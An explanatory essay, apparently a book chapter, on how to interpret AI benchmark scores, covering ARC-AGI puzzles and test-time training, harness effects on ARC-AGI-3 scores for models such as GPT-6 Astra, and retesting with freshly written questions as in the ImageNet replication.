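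An emulator normally waits for a program's next action, so Go-Explore and RND had the same benefit as a model that stops to reason. Unlike that model, though, their networks choose actions quickly enough to play at normal speed. The pauses therefore weaken a claim about real-time play more than a claim about planning or exploration.

A bigger problem is that Astra may have had prior knowledge of the game. People have been writing guides to it for decades, and TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge* page offers recorded runs and describes a bug that lets Panama Joe climb through the air. If such material was in the training data, the model may have known where the keys were and which doors to open. Following directions through a hazardous maze is an achievement for a general model, but the game became a milestone because programs had to find the way themselves.

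The video would not settle whether the Metaculus condition was met either. A player can finish a level without visiting all 24 of its rooms, so reaching level 3 doesn't prove that Astra explored them all. A judge would also have to decide whether a model that had read a guide had learned the game "based on just visual inputs", and whether the 100 hours should include the time it spent reasoning while the game was paused. Rearranging the rooms and moving the keys would make the test more informative, because a guide to the original game would then give wrong directions.

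## Few-shot puzzles: test-time training and synthetic data on ARC

Each of François Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Developers can prepare a model for this kind of puzzle, though not for a particular hidden one. The teams that won the 2024 and 2025 contests trained their models on large numbers of artificial puzzles, then trained them again during the test on the examples that came with each puzzle.

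### The puzzles and their defenses

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three. The same rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. For example, the rule might be to delete everything except the largest shape, or to move objects as if gravity were pulling them. The solver then receives a new input grid and has at most two attempts to produce the output with every cell right. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge beyond ideas that children acquire by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count.

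Unlike a Winograd schema, an ARC puzzle has no written answer choices that might contain clues. Random guessing is also very unlikely to succeed, since even a 3-by-3 grid can be colored in $10^9$ ways.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the other defenses of ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 version. Of its 1,000 puzzles, 800 are public and 100 are private. The other 100 are "semi-private" because ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the contests, has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models. Contest entries run without internet access on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. In 2024 each entry had up to 12 hours on a single graphics processor, about $10 worth of computing. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

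The private set did not change after 2019. Over four contests, the organizers reported roughly 10,000 scores on it to participants, who could learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each score.

### Program search

In the first contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. Its author wrote a set of small grid operations, and the program tried combinations of them until it found one that turned every example input into the matching output. It then applied that combination to the test input. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added step. With 100 operations, there are $100^4$, or 100 million, four-step sequences, so a search soon runs out of time on complicated rules. No deep-learning entry scored above 1% that year, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on the public evaluation puzzles.

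Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, counting every puzzle that at least one entry solved. Chollet and colleagues infer that much of the test was open to brute force and gave no useful signal about general intelligence. The 49% overstates what a single program could have scored, because it would have had to pick the right entry's answer for each puzzle. But the inference seems right, since a later brute-force entry reached 40% on its own.

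Language models made the search more selective. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, test them on the examples and debug the most promising ones. His system scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a similar system could reach 85%, the grand-prize target, if it wrote about 100 million programs per puzzle. That would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles, so an ARC score is hard to interpret without knowing the computing budget.

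### Artificial puzzles and test-time training

A few hundred public puzzles is little training data for a neural network, so researchers made more. Michael Hodel wrote code that generates unlimited new examples of the 400 public training puzzles, and another group released 400,000 artificial puzzles in the style of ARC. Training on these puzzles targets the benchmark, though the competition rules allowed it. They can teach a model the format and the concepts that puzzle writers tend to combine, but they don't reveal the rules behind the test puzzles.

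*Test-time training* deals with the part that developers can't prepare for, by updating the model's weights on the examples of a test puzzle just before it answers. A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. Augment the examples. Copy the puzzle's example pairs many times, rotating, flipping or recoloring the input and output of each pair in the same way. A pair can have eight orientations, and there are 362,880 ways to rearrange nine colors while leaving the tenth alone, so one pair can have almost three million variants.
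2. Update the weights. Train the model on these copies to produce the outputs from the inputs, which creates a separate version of the model for this puzzle.
3. Predict under several transformations. Give the new version the test input in several orientations and colorings, and reverse the transformation on each answer.
4. Vote. Submit the answers that come up most often.

The correct answer to the test input plays no part in this, so the method uses only what any solver is entitled to see.

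The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, replaced the vote with a more careful check. Their model looks at each candidate answer $y$ again under every transformation $T_j$ and estimates how probable it is. The score combines these estimates:

$$S(y)=\prod_j p\big(T_j(y)\mid T_j(\text{puzzle})\big).$$

The check favors answers that are reasonably probable under every transformation. With two transformations, an answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09, while an answer with 0.5 under both scores 0.25.

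The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set. MindsAI, the team that pioneered test-time training for ARC in 2023, scored 55.5% but won no prize because it didn't publish its code. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted the output grid directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. The winning entries also had better training data and better ways of choosing between answers, but the gap is so large that test-time training probably accounts for much of it.

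One of the 2024 systems may have been fitted too closely to the public puzzles. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used test-time training to score 62.8% on the public evaluation set but only 47.5% on the semi-private one, and the organizers treat a gap of more than 10 points as overfitting. Any difference in difficulty between the sets is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Greenblatt's system scored almost the same on both.

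### Two models called o3

In December 2024, a few weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman puts the cost at $200 per puzzle. His system had held the public record for two weeks, with a score of 53.6%.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this model on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, so this broke no rule, but there was no score for the same model without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored 53% at its medium reasoning setting, about 23 points lower. It used less computing than the preview, and OpenAI said it had not trained the released model on ARC puzzles. Because several things changed at once, the drop doesn't show how much the ARC training had contributed. Customers never received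 the system behind the December headline, much as they never received the version of Llama 4 behind Meta's leaderboard score.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 contest

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in early 2025. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles for the running leaderboard and another 120 private ones for the final result, so teams' scores during a contest no longer reveal information about the final puzzles.

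*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who attempted it, all members of the public with no special training. This is partly because the designers kept only puzzles that people had solved. So people can solve every puzzle, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams. The winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle, and the next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. NVARC's members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, work for NVIDIA, which said in its announcement that many treat the contest as a "real-time pulse check" on progress toward artificial general intelligence. For their highly targeted entry, they fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), made heavy use of artificial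 puzzles and built on the ARChitects' test-time training. The result is good evidence that a small team can make a cheap system for this kind of puzzle, but it gives little reason to expect the system to be good at anything else.

ARC-AGI-2 left out the puzzles that brute force could solve, but better search can still solve some of those that remain. Case and Danger's program, which uses no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

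### What the small networks learned

Some surprising results came from networks thousands of times smaller than a large language model. In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 puzzles, and attributed the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details.

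In tests reported in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles, lower than Sapient's figure but still impressive for its size. Ablations showed that the two-module design contributed little. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary transformer, the standard type of network in language models, the score came within about 5 points of the original, although nobody had tuned the replacement. A less publicized part of the system, in which HRM feeds its answer back into itself and revises it, mattered much more. Allowing one revision during training raised the score by 13 points compared with allowing none.

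Sapient trained HRM on the example pairs of 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles. The training did not include the answers to the test inputs, so this was not contamination. In the most important ablation, ARC Prize trained HRM only on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, and the score fell from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore kept about three-quarters of its score without the other 560 puzzles. ARC Prize concludes that HRM is essentially a form of test-time training that starts from an untrained network.

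HRM also can't attempt a puzzle that was absent from its training. When it answers, it receives the input grid and an identification number for the puzzle, but not the example pairs, so it must already have learned which rule goes with which number. Before it can solve a new puzzle, its developers have to add that puzzle's examples to the training data and retrain it. The trained network therefore isn't a general solver even of ARC puzzles, although the training procedure can be applied to new ones.

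ARC Prize also calls the benefit of learning from other puzzles limited, which may understate it. Its 31% run still trained on 400 puzzles together, so each could have helped with the others. The researchers guess that training on one puzzle at a time would give about 21%, the score of a similar system that works that way. If they are right, nearly half of the original 41% came from learning shared across puzzles.

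The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, supports the finding about the design. It replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of only 7 million parameters and keeps the repeated revision. The network holds a current answer and a set of working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the notes to revise the answer. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and won the 2025 prize for best paper.

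Later small systems have roughly matched or beaten TRM on ARC-AGI-1 but, like TRM, they do far worse on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that the company designed around the grids' two-dimensional layout.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
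|---|---|---|
| HRM, measured by ARC Prize | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 76% | 17% |

These are the developers' own scores, except for HRM's, and some come from public puzzles. Systems built on large language models also scored lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Berman reports 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for a program that writes candidate rules in plain English and revises them. Much of the drop must therefore be due to ARC-AGI-2 being harder, so it doesn't prove that the small systems are narrow.

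### Overfitting through knowledge

General commercial models soon passed the contest entries on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 per puzzle. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5%, well above the contest's 85% target. Commercial models don't have to fit within Kaggle's limits, so these scores don't show that anyone has met the target at the contest's price.

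Even before the 92.5% result, Chollet and colleagues argued that scores on both versions had become harder to interpret. They accept that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can now solve puzzles somewhat unlike those in their training, and they call this genuine progress. But they think this ability also allows a new kind of overfitting. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model that has seen a great deal of public ARC material can use its knowledge of ARC to do well on the hidden puzzles without having memorized any of them. Keeping the test set private doesn't prevent this.

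Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colors. But in its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which are the colors ARC's own displays use for those numbers. The model had no obvious reason to mention colors, and matching the ten colors to the ten numbers at random would get both right only once in 90 times.

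This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had learned about ARC, but only weak evidence that the knowledge raised its score. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't tell a solver what to do with the green cells. But knowing the color code is probably a sign of wider familiarity with the puzzles, which could help, for instance by suggesting which kinds of rule to try first. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the size of the effect or tell whether it is accidental or intentional. Either is plausible, because ARC puzzles, solutions and discussions are all over the public internet, and a company could have trained on them without aiming at the test.

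ARC Prize also had some stake in the conclusion, since it was about to release ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with interactive games. But its argument fits what other researchers have observed. Vakde writes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles, the kind of similarity the argument requires. Giving each puzzle a different rule prevents a system from relying on stored answers, but does much less to prevent it from relying on a good knowledge of how puzzle writers think.

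The 92.5% is therefore strong evidence that a general model can solve new puzzles of this kind. Finding out how far the ability extends beyond such puzzles would require testing the model on an unfamiliar format.

The contest entries may still improve. Case and Danger combined their search program with NVARC's 2025 entry and scored 31.53% on the 2026 Kaggle leaderboard. That leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles, while NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set, so part of the gain may come from the change of puzzles. ARC Prize set 2 November 2026 as the deadline for entries and 4 December for the results. It announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that this would be the last official Kaggle contest to use ARC-AGI-2. The original terms gave most of the guaranteed prize money to the top-scoring entry, but a later version gives the $275,000 grand prize to the best written account of a solution,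 judged on six criteria.

### A general way to adapt, or a method for grids

Language models' weights normally stay fixed after training, and Chollet and colleagues see test-time training as a general remedy for this weakness. In their report on the 2024 contest, they predicted that it would become popular from 2026 and become the main way for such models to improve on tasks outside their training. The basic idea supports this view, since it needs only a few worked examples of a new task and isn't specific to colored grids.

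The winning pipelines, however, relied on domain knowledge. Rotating, flipping and recoloring work well because they leave an ARC puzzle solvable, with an equivalent rule. Few other tasks allow such changes. Mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, and swapping the words in a sentence usually ruins its meaning. The best entries also depended on artificial ARC puzzles, and some used networks designed for two-dimensional grids. The gains from these parts would not carry over to a task without grids.

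Test-time training also seems to help on other tasks, though less than on ARC. In a later version of their paper, Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, mostly in text. It raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points over only showing the model the same examples. On ARC, it had multiplied the scores of comparable models several times. Part of the difference may be that language models were already fairly good at the text problems, so they had less room to improve.

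The forecast of wide use is harder to support. A year later, Chollet and colleagues' commercial examples were models that revise a long chain of reasoning, rather than models that update their weights for each task. Companies have a practical reason to prefer this, because one fixed model can serve every customer, while test-time training produces a new version for each problem. Test-time training on an unfamiliar task also requires someone to find useful training examples and work out which changes to them preserve the underlying rule. For ARC, the developers had worked out which changes to use before the test began.

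## Separating the model from the software around it

Developers can also raise a model's score without more training by changing its harness, the software around it. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. OpenAI announced the higher figure, and critics replied that it was due to the harness rather than the model.

### What a harness does

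A language model can use material from earlier requests only if the harness sends it again. Lehmann and Vahdati note in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) that a harness also controls how the system recovers from errors and how much computing it uses. In a game, the harness might send the model either a picture of the screen or a list of objects, along with either the whole record of play or only the last few moves. It might let the model write code to test a plan, or accept only the next action.

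These choices can greatly affect a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the harness can also change which model scores higher. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses. Agreement was 0.85 on one test and 0.15 on another, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

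Some apparent harness effects are noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved a model's score by up to four tasks out of 15, but rerunning one model with nothing changed moved its score by two tasks.

### The games and the scoring

ARC's earlier versions gave the solver worked examples, but ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in an unfamiliar game with no instructions. In the format described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win each of several levels. The benchmark has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games.

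The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful human tester completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. The human action count is at or close to the median among testers who finished the level, so it excludes those who failed. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

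### A dispute about memory

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and refused to use harnesses built for the test. Its evidence for this policy came from a trial in which researchers it hired built harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the full public set. A harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

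The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such harnesses are a poor measure of progress toward general intelligence, which seems right. It also concludes that the format in which models received the games did not limit their performance. That doesn't follow, because a successful harness may have made up for a weakness in the standard setup.

Scores stayed low for months. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives the best official result on 30 June as 1.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

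OpenAI investigated and published its findings on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found two problems with the official harness:

- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
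- Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so there was room for at most 42 grids before the model began to lose the start of the game.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and *compaction* replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces). OpenAI recommends that developers use both settings through its newer programming interface, the Responses API. It also advises people comparing models to rely on tests that use these settings, because those tests best match how customers use its products.

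The result is good evidence that poor memory had lowered Sol's score. It does not show that Sol was better than Opus 5, despite The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol had done worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones. If the two settings had multiplied its semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22% there.

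In a reply that The Decoder added to its article, Chollet conceded part of OpenAI's point. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all users of the company's API could switch on. He still ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

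### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can keep notes for the whole game, but the harness does not preserve the model's hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction for long conversations. ARC Prize published the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

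| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, though it usually costs more, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. The better memory saved money in the same way. The 99.9% is the highest of several adapter scores that are close together and show no clear trend with effort, so its lead is probably luck. Choosing it over the others barely overstates the model's performance.

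More surprisingly, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If that setting really stops all hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve and must have helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping a fuller record of the game.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, with no help designed by its maker. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its maker intended it to have. ARC Prize reports the two results separately, and its testing policy says that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

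Neither harness is fully neutral. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning is at a disadvantage when the harness discards that reasoning, and the human testers who set the baseline could remember theirs. The Standard harness may also reward a model for writing good notes, which is a useful skill but not the same as learning a game quickly.

Both the model and the harness made a large difference. In the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Keeping Astra and changing the harness added another 37 points. Lehmann and Vahdati found a similar dependence on both when they had models write their own harnesses for the public games, then had different models play with some of those harnesses. Two weaker models, Terra and Luna, still did poorly with harnesses written by Sol, and Sol scored close to zero with harnesses written by Anthropic's Sonnet.

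### Harnesses written for a test

A harness can also contain a strategy for a particular kind of problem. For ARC-AGI-2, the company Poetiq built a *refinement loop*, in which a model proposes a solution, receives feedback and tries again. ARC puzzles suit this method because the model can check a proposed rule against the examples. Chollet and colleagues verified that the loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. On 100 puzzles, that would mean 23 more correct answers for about $3,000 more, or roughly $130 each.

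Some of the gain may have come from the extra computing rather than from Poetiq's design. For $31, one could run Gemini 3 Pro on the same puzzle 38 times and submit the most common answers. Comparing the loop with this method at equal cost would show how much the loop added. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. This suggests that the loop works with more than one model, but not that it works on other tasks. Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement harnesses they had seen as domain-specific.

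Several harnesses have achieved nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, announced one such result with Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. It compared the result with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, which came from different games. The harness saves every move in a log that the model can search and lets the model write and run programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games.

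Strands describes its ARC-AGI-3 harness as the same minimal harness that its customers use. The toolkit may be general, but the published code also contains parts written for this test, such as a reminder of how to write the game actions. Its method comes from PRO-LONG, a research harness that others had already tried on ARC-AGI-3. High scores on the public games are weak evidence in any case. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a "harness" that replays moves people had made and scores 100% on those games.

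A harness can become too closely fitted to a few games even when a model writes it. In the study by Lehmann and Vahdati, each model wrote a harness, saw how it did on five games and revised it twice. The researchers repeated this 27 times across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, and tested every version on 20 other games. The revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games but by only 2.8 on the other 20, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The two groups of games had started with similar scores, so most of the improvement seems to have been specific to the five games.

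### Astra's run through Portal

In September a user called CozyBlaze had Astra play through Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. Mark Tyson of Tom's Hardware reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls (uses of outside software) and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's usual prices. It lasted about 24 hours because the harness paused the game while Astra thought, as happened in Astra's Montezuma's Revenge run. Astra received screenshots and information about the player's position, then sent a sequence of moves for the harness to carry out.

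Both kinds of help removed part of the difficulty. Pausing gave Astra unlimited time to plan each move, and the position data helped it keep track of where it was, which a human player has to judge from the screen. Portal has also been on sale since 2007, so Astra's training data probably included solutions. CozyBlaze says nobody should treat the run as a benchmark. The run is still decent evidence that a general model can carry out a very long series of actions in a three-dimensional game when software handles the timing and reports its position.

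### Two questions about a harness

These cases suggest two questions for deciding whether a harness should count as part of a general system. Does the same harness, unchanged, help on tasks it was not written for? And would an ordinary user have it when starting a new task? If the user has to find a harness made for that task, the answer to the second question is no, even if the code is public.

| Harness | Helps unchanged on other tasks? | Would an ordinary user have it? |
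|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two settings, as in the Provider Adapter | Probably | Yes, in ChatGPT and Codex |
| Duke's harness for ARC-AGI-3 | No, it failed on another game in the same test | No |
| Poetiq's refinement loop | Not shown; it was built for ARC puzzles | No |
| Strands' harness | The toolkit probably does, but not the ARC parts | Only the toolkit |
| CozyBlaze's Portal software | Not shown; it was set up to control Portal | No |

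The first answer is only "probably" because OpenAI gives scores only for ARC-AGI-3. The company says other public tests have also understated its models' abilities by dropping their reasoning, but it doesn't name them. A few before-and-after scores on unrelated tasks would settle the question.

If both answers are yes, it is fair to credit the model and harness as one general system. If the first answer is no, the score mainly shows what the model can do after somebody has worked out a strategy for it. The second question also points to a limitation of the Standard harness, which gives Astra a worse memory than it has in ChatGPT.

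The answers can change as companies build good ideas into their products. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. A version of Poetiq's loop that worked on many tasks could also become part of a model.

### Whether the result was AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. A footnote says that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed to match real use, and that the changes do not specifically target the test. The footnote does not mention that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a remark quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, suggesting that people may one day date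 the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

ARC Prize praised the result but did not accept that conclusion. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra a step change and said it had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, because it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, attributes that figure to a run with the adapter. But ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. According to Buntz, ARC Prize's reason is that the games are bounded and deterministic, while much of what people do is open-ended.

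TNW objected to the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8%, which it admitted repeating in its own coverage. It also argued that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. The first objection is correct, because OpenAI's table combines the effects of a better model and a better harness. The second is weaker, because any developer can use the adapter's features, as TNW notes, and customers get similar ones in ChatGPT. TNW's headline also overstates the harness's effect, since the same two settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games.

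Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that a general model can learn short, unfamiliar games efficiently, and the 62.7% score supports this without relying on OpenAI's settings. The AGI claim needs much more evidence, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Even a perfect score in the Standard harness would cover only the skills needed for games played on a small grid that changes only when the player moves.

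## Repeating the test with fresh questions

Pair scoring and the other checks used on Winograd schemas rely on a test's existing questions. Testers can also write new questions in the same way as the old ones and run the same systems on both sets. This checks the narrowest kind of transfer, because the new questions are as similar to the old ones as the testers can make them. If the new questions are no harder but a system does much worse on them, part of its original score probably depended on the particular questions in the test.

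### Writing a matched set

The procedure has four steps:

1. Follow the original recipe, with the same sources, the same instructions and the same kind of writers.
2. Match the difficulty. Compare the two sets on features such as the number of steps in a solution, and have people try both. It also helps to test models whose training data are older than the original test, since they can't have trained on it.
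3. Run the same systems on both sets with the same prompts and harness. Keep the new questions private until then.
4. Compare how far each score drops and whether the ranking changes.

The second step is the hardest. Test makers can avoid it by writing more questions than they need and hiding a random share of them from the start. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which offers a checklist for benchmark makers, recommends keeping such a reserve, but few older tests have one.

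### Drops and rankings

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide the change in a system's error rate into three parts. Let $L_S$ be its error rate on the old questions and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new ones, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the rates it would have on an unlimited supply of each kind. Then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}) .$$

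The first part is the advantage a system gets from training on the old questions or from its developers tuning it to them. The second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new questions. The third is luck in which new questions the testers wrote, and it shrinks as the new set grows.

If only one system is retested, nobody can tell how much of the drop in its score comes from harder questions and how much from contamination or targeting. Comparing several systems helps. Harder questions should lower every score and leave the ranking much as it was. Contamination and targeting vary between developers, so they should make some scores drop more than others and change the ranking. The exception is a test that every developer has prepared for equally, because all the scores would then drop together, as if the new questions were harder.

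Harder questions don't cost every system the same number of points, though. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues describe, a system has skill $s$, and the difficulty of the questions follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its expected score is

$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new questions are harder by an amount that takes one system from 95% to 87%, the same change takes another from 70% to 51%. But two systems with the same old score have the same skill in this model, so they should also have the same new score, however hard the new questions are. The clearest comparison is therefore between systems that were level on the old test.

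### A worked example

Suppose two models both scored 90% on 1,000 old questions, then 88% and 74% on 200 new ones. The 95% margin of error for a score $p$ on $n$ questions is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Old score | 90% (88.1 to 91.9) | 90% (88.1 to 91.9) |
| New score | 88% (83.5 to 92.5) | 74% (67.9 to 80.1) |
| Drop in points | 2 (−2.9 to 6.9) | 16 (9.6 to 22.4) |

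Chance could easily explain the first model's drop, although a real drop of up to 7 points is also possible. Chance can't explain the second model's drop, and harder questions are unlikely to explain it either, because the first model started at the same score and hardly dropped. The two new scores differ by 14 points, with an interval of about 6 to 22.

The second model's preparation therefore probably helped it with the old questions in particular. Its lower score on the new ones could also have an innocent cause, such as larger numbers, which would lower the score of a model that is poor at arithmetic but not of one that is better at it. Testers can check for this by looking at which questions the model missed.

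The second model still answered 74% of the new questions correctly, so the drop does not prove that it had only memorized answers. That score is now the best estimate of its ability on questions of this type. The test of the first model could have missed a small drop, because 200 questions are too few to detect one. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points for a score of 90% would take about 860 questions.

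### ImageNet rebuilt

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image-recognition programs. For ImageNet, they took photos from Flickr, as the original makers had, uploaded around the same time as the originals. Crowd workers then picked out the photos that showed a given object.

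On the 10,000 new ImageNet photos, scores fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The program with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed, and the stronger programs tended to lose slightly less. If years of tuning on the same photos had caused the drop, the later programs should have lost more, because their developers had built on the earlier tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were probably harder.

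They also showed how easily this can happen. They made three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photos. The sets differed in how often workers had picked each photo as an example of its object.

| How they chose the photos | Average share of workers who picked each photo | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
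| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

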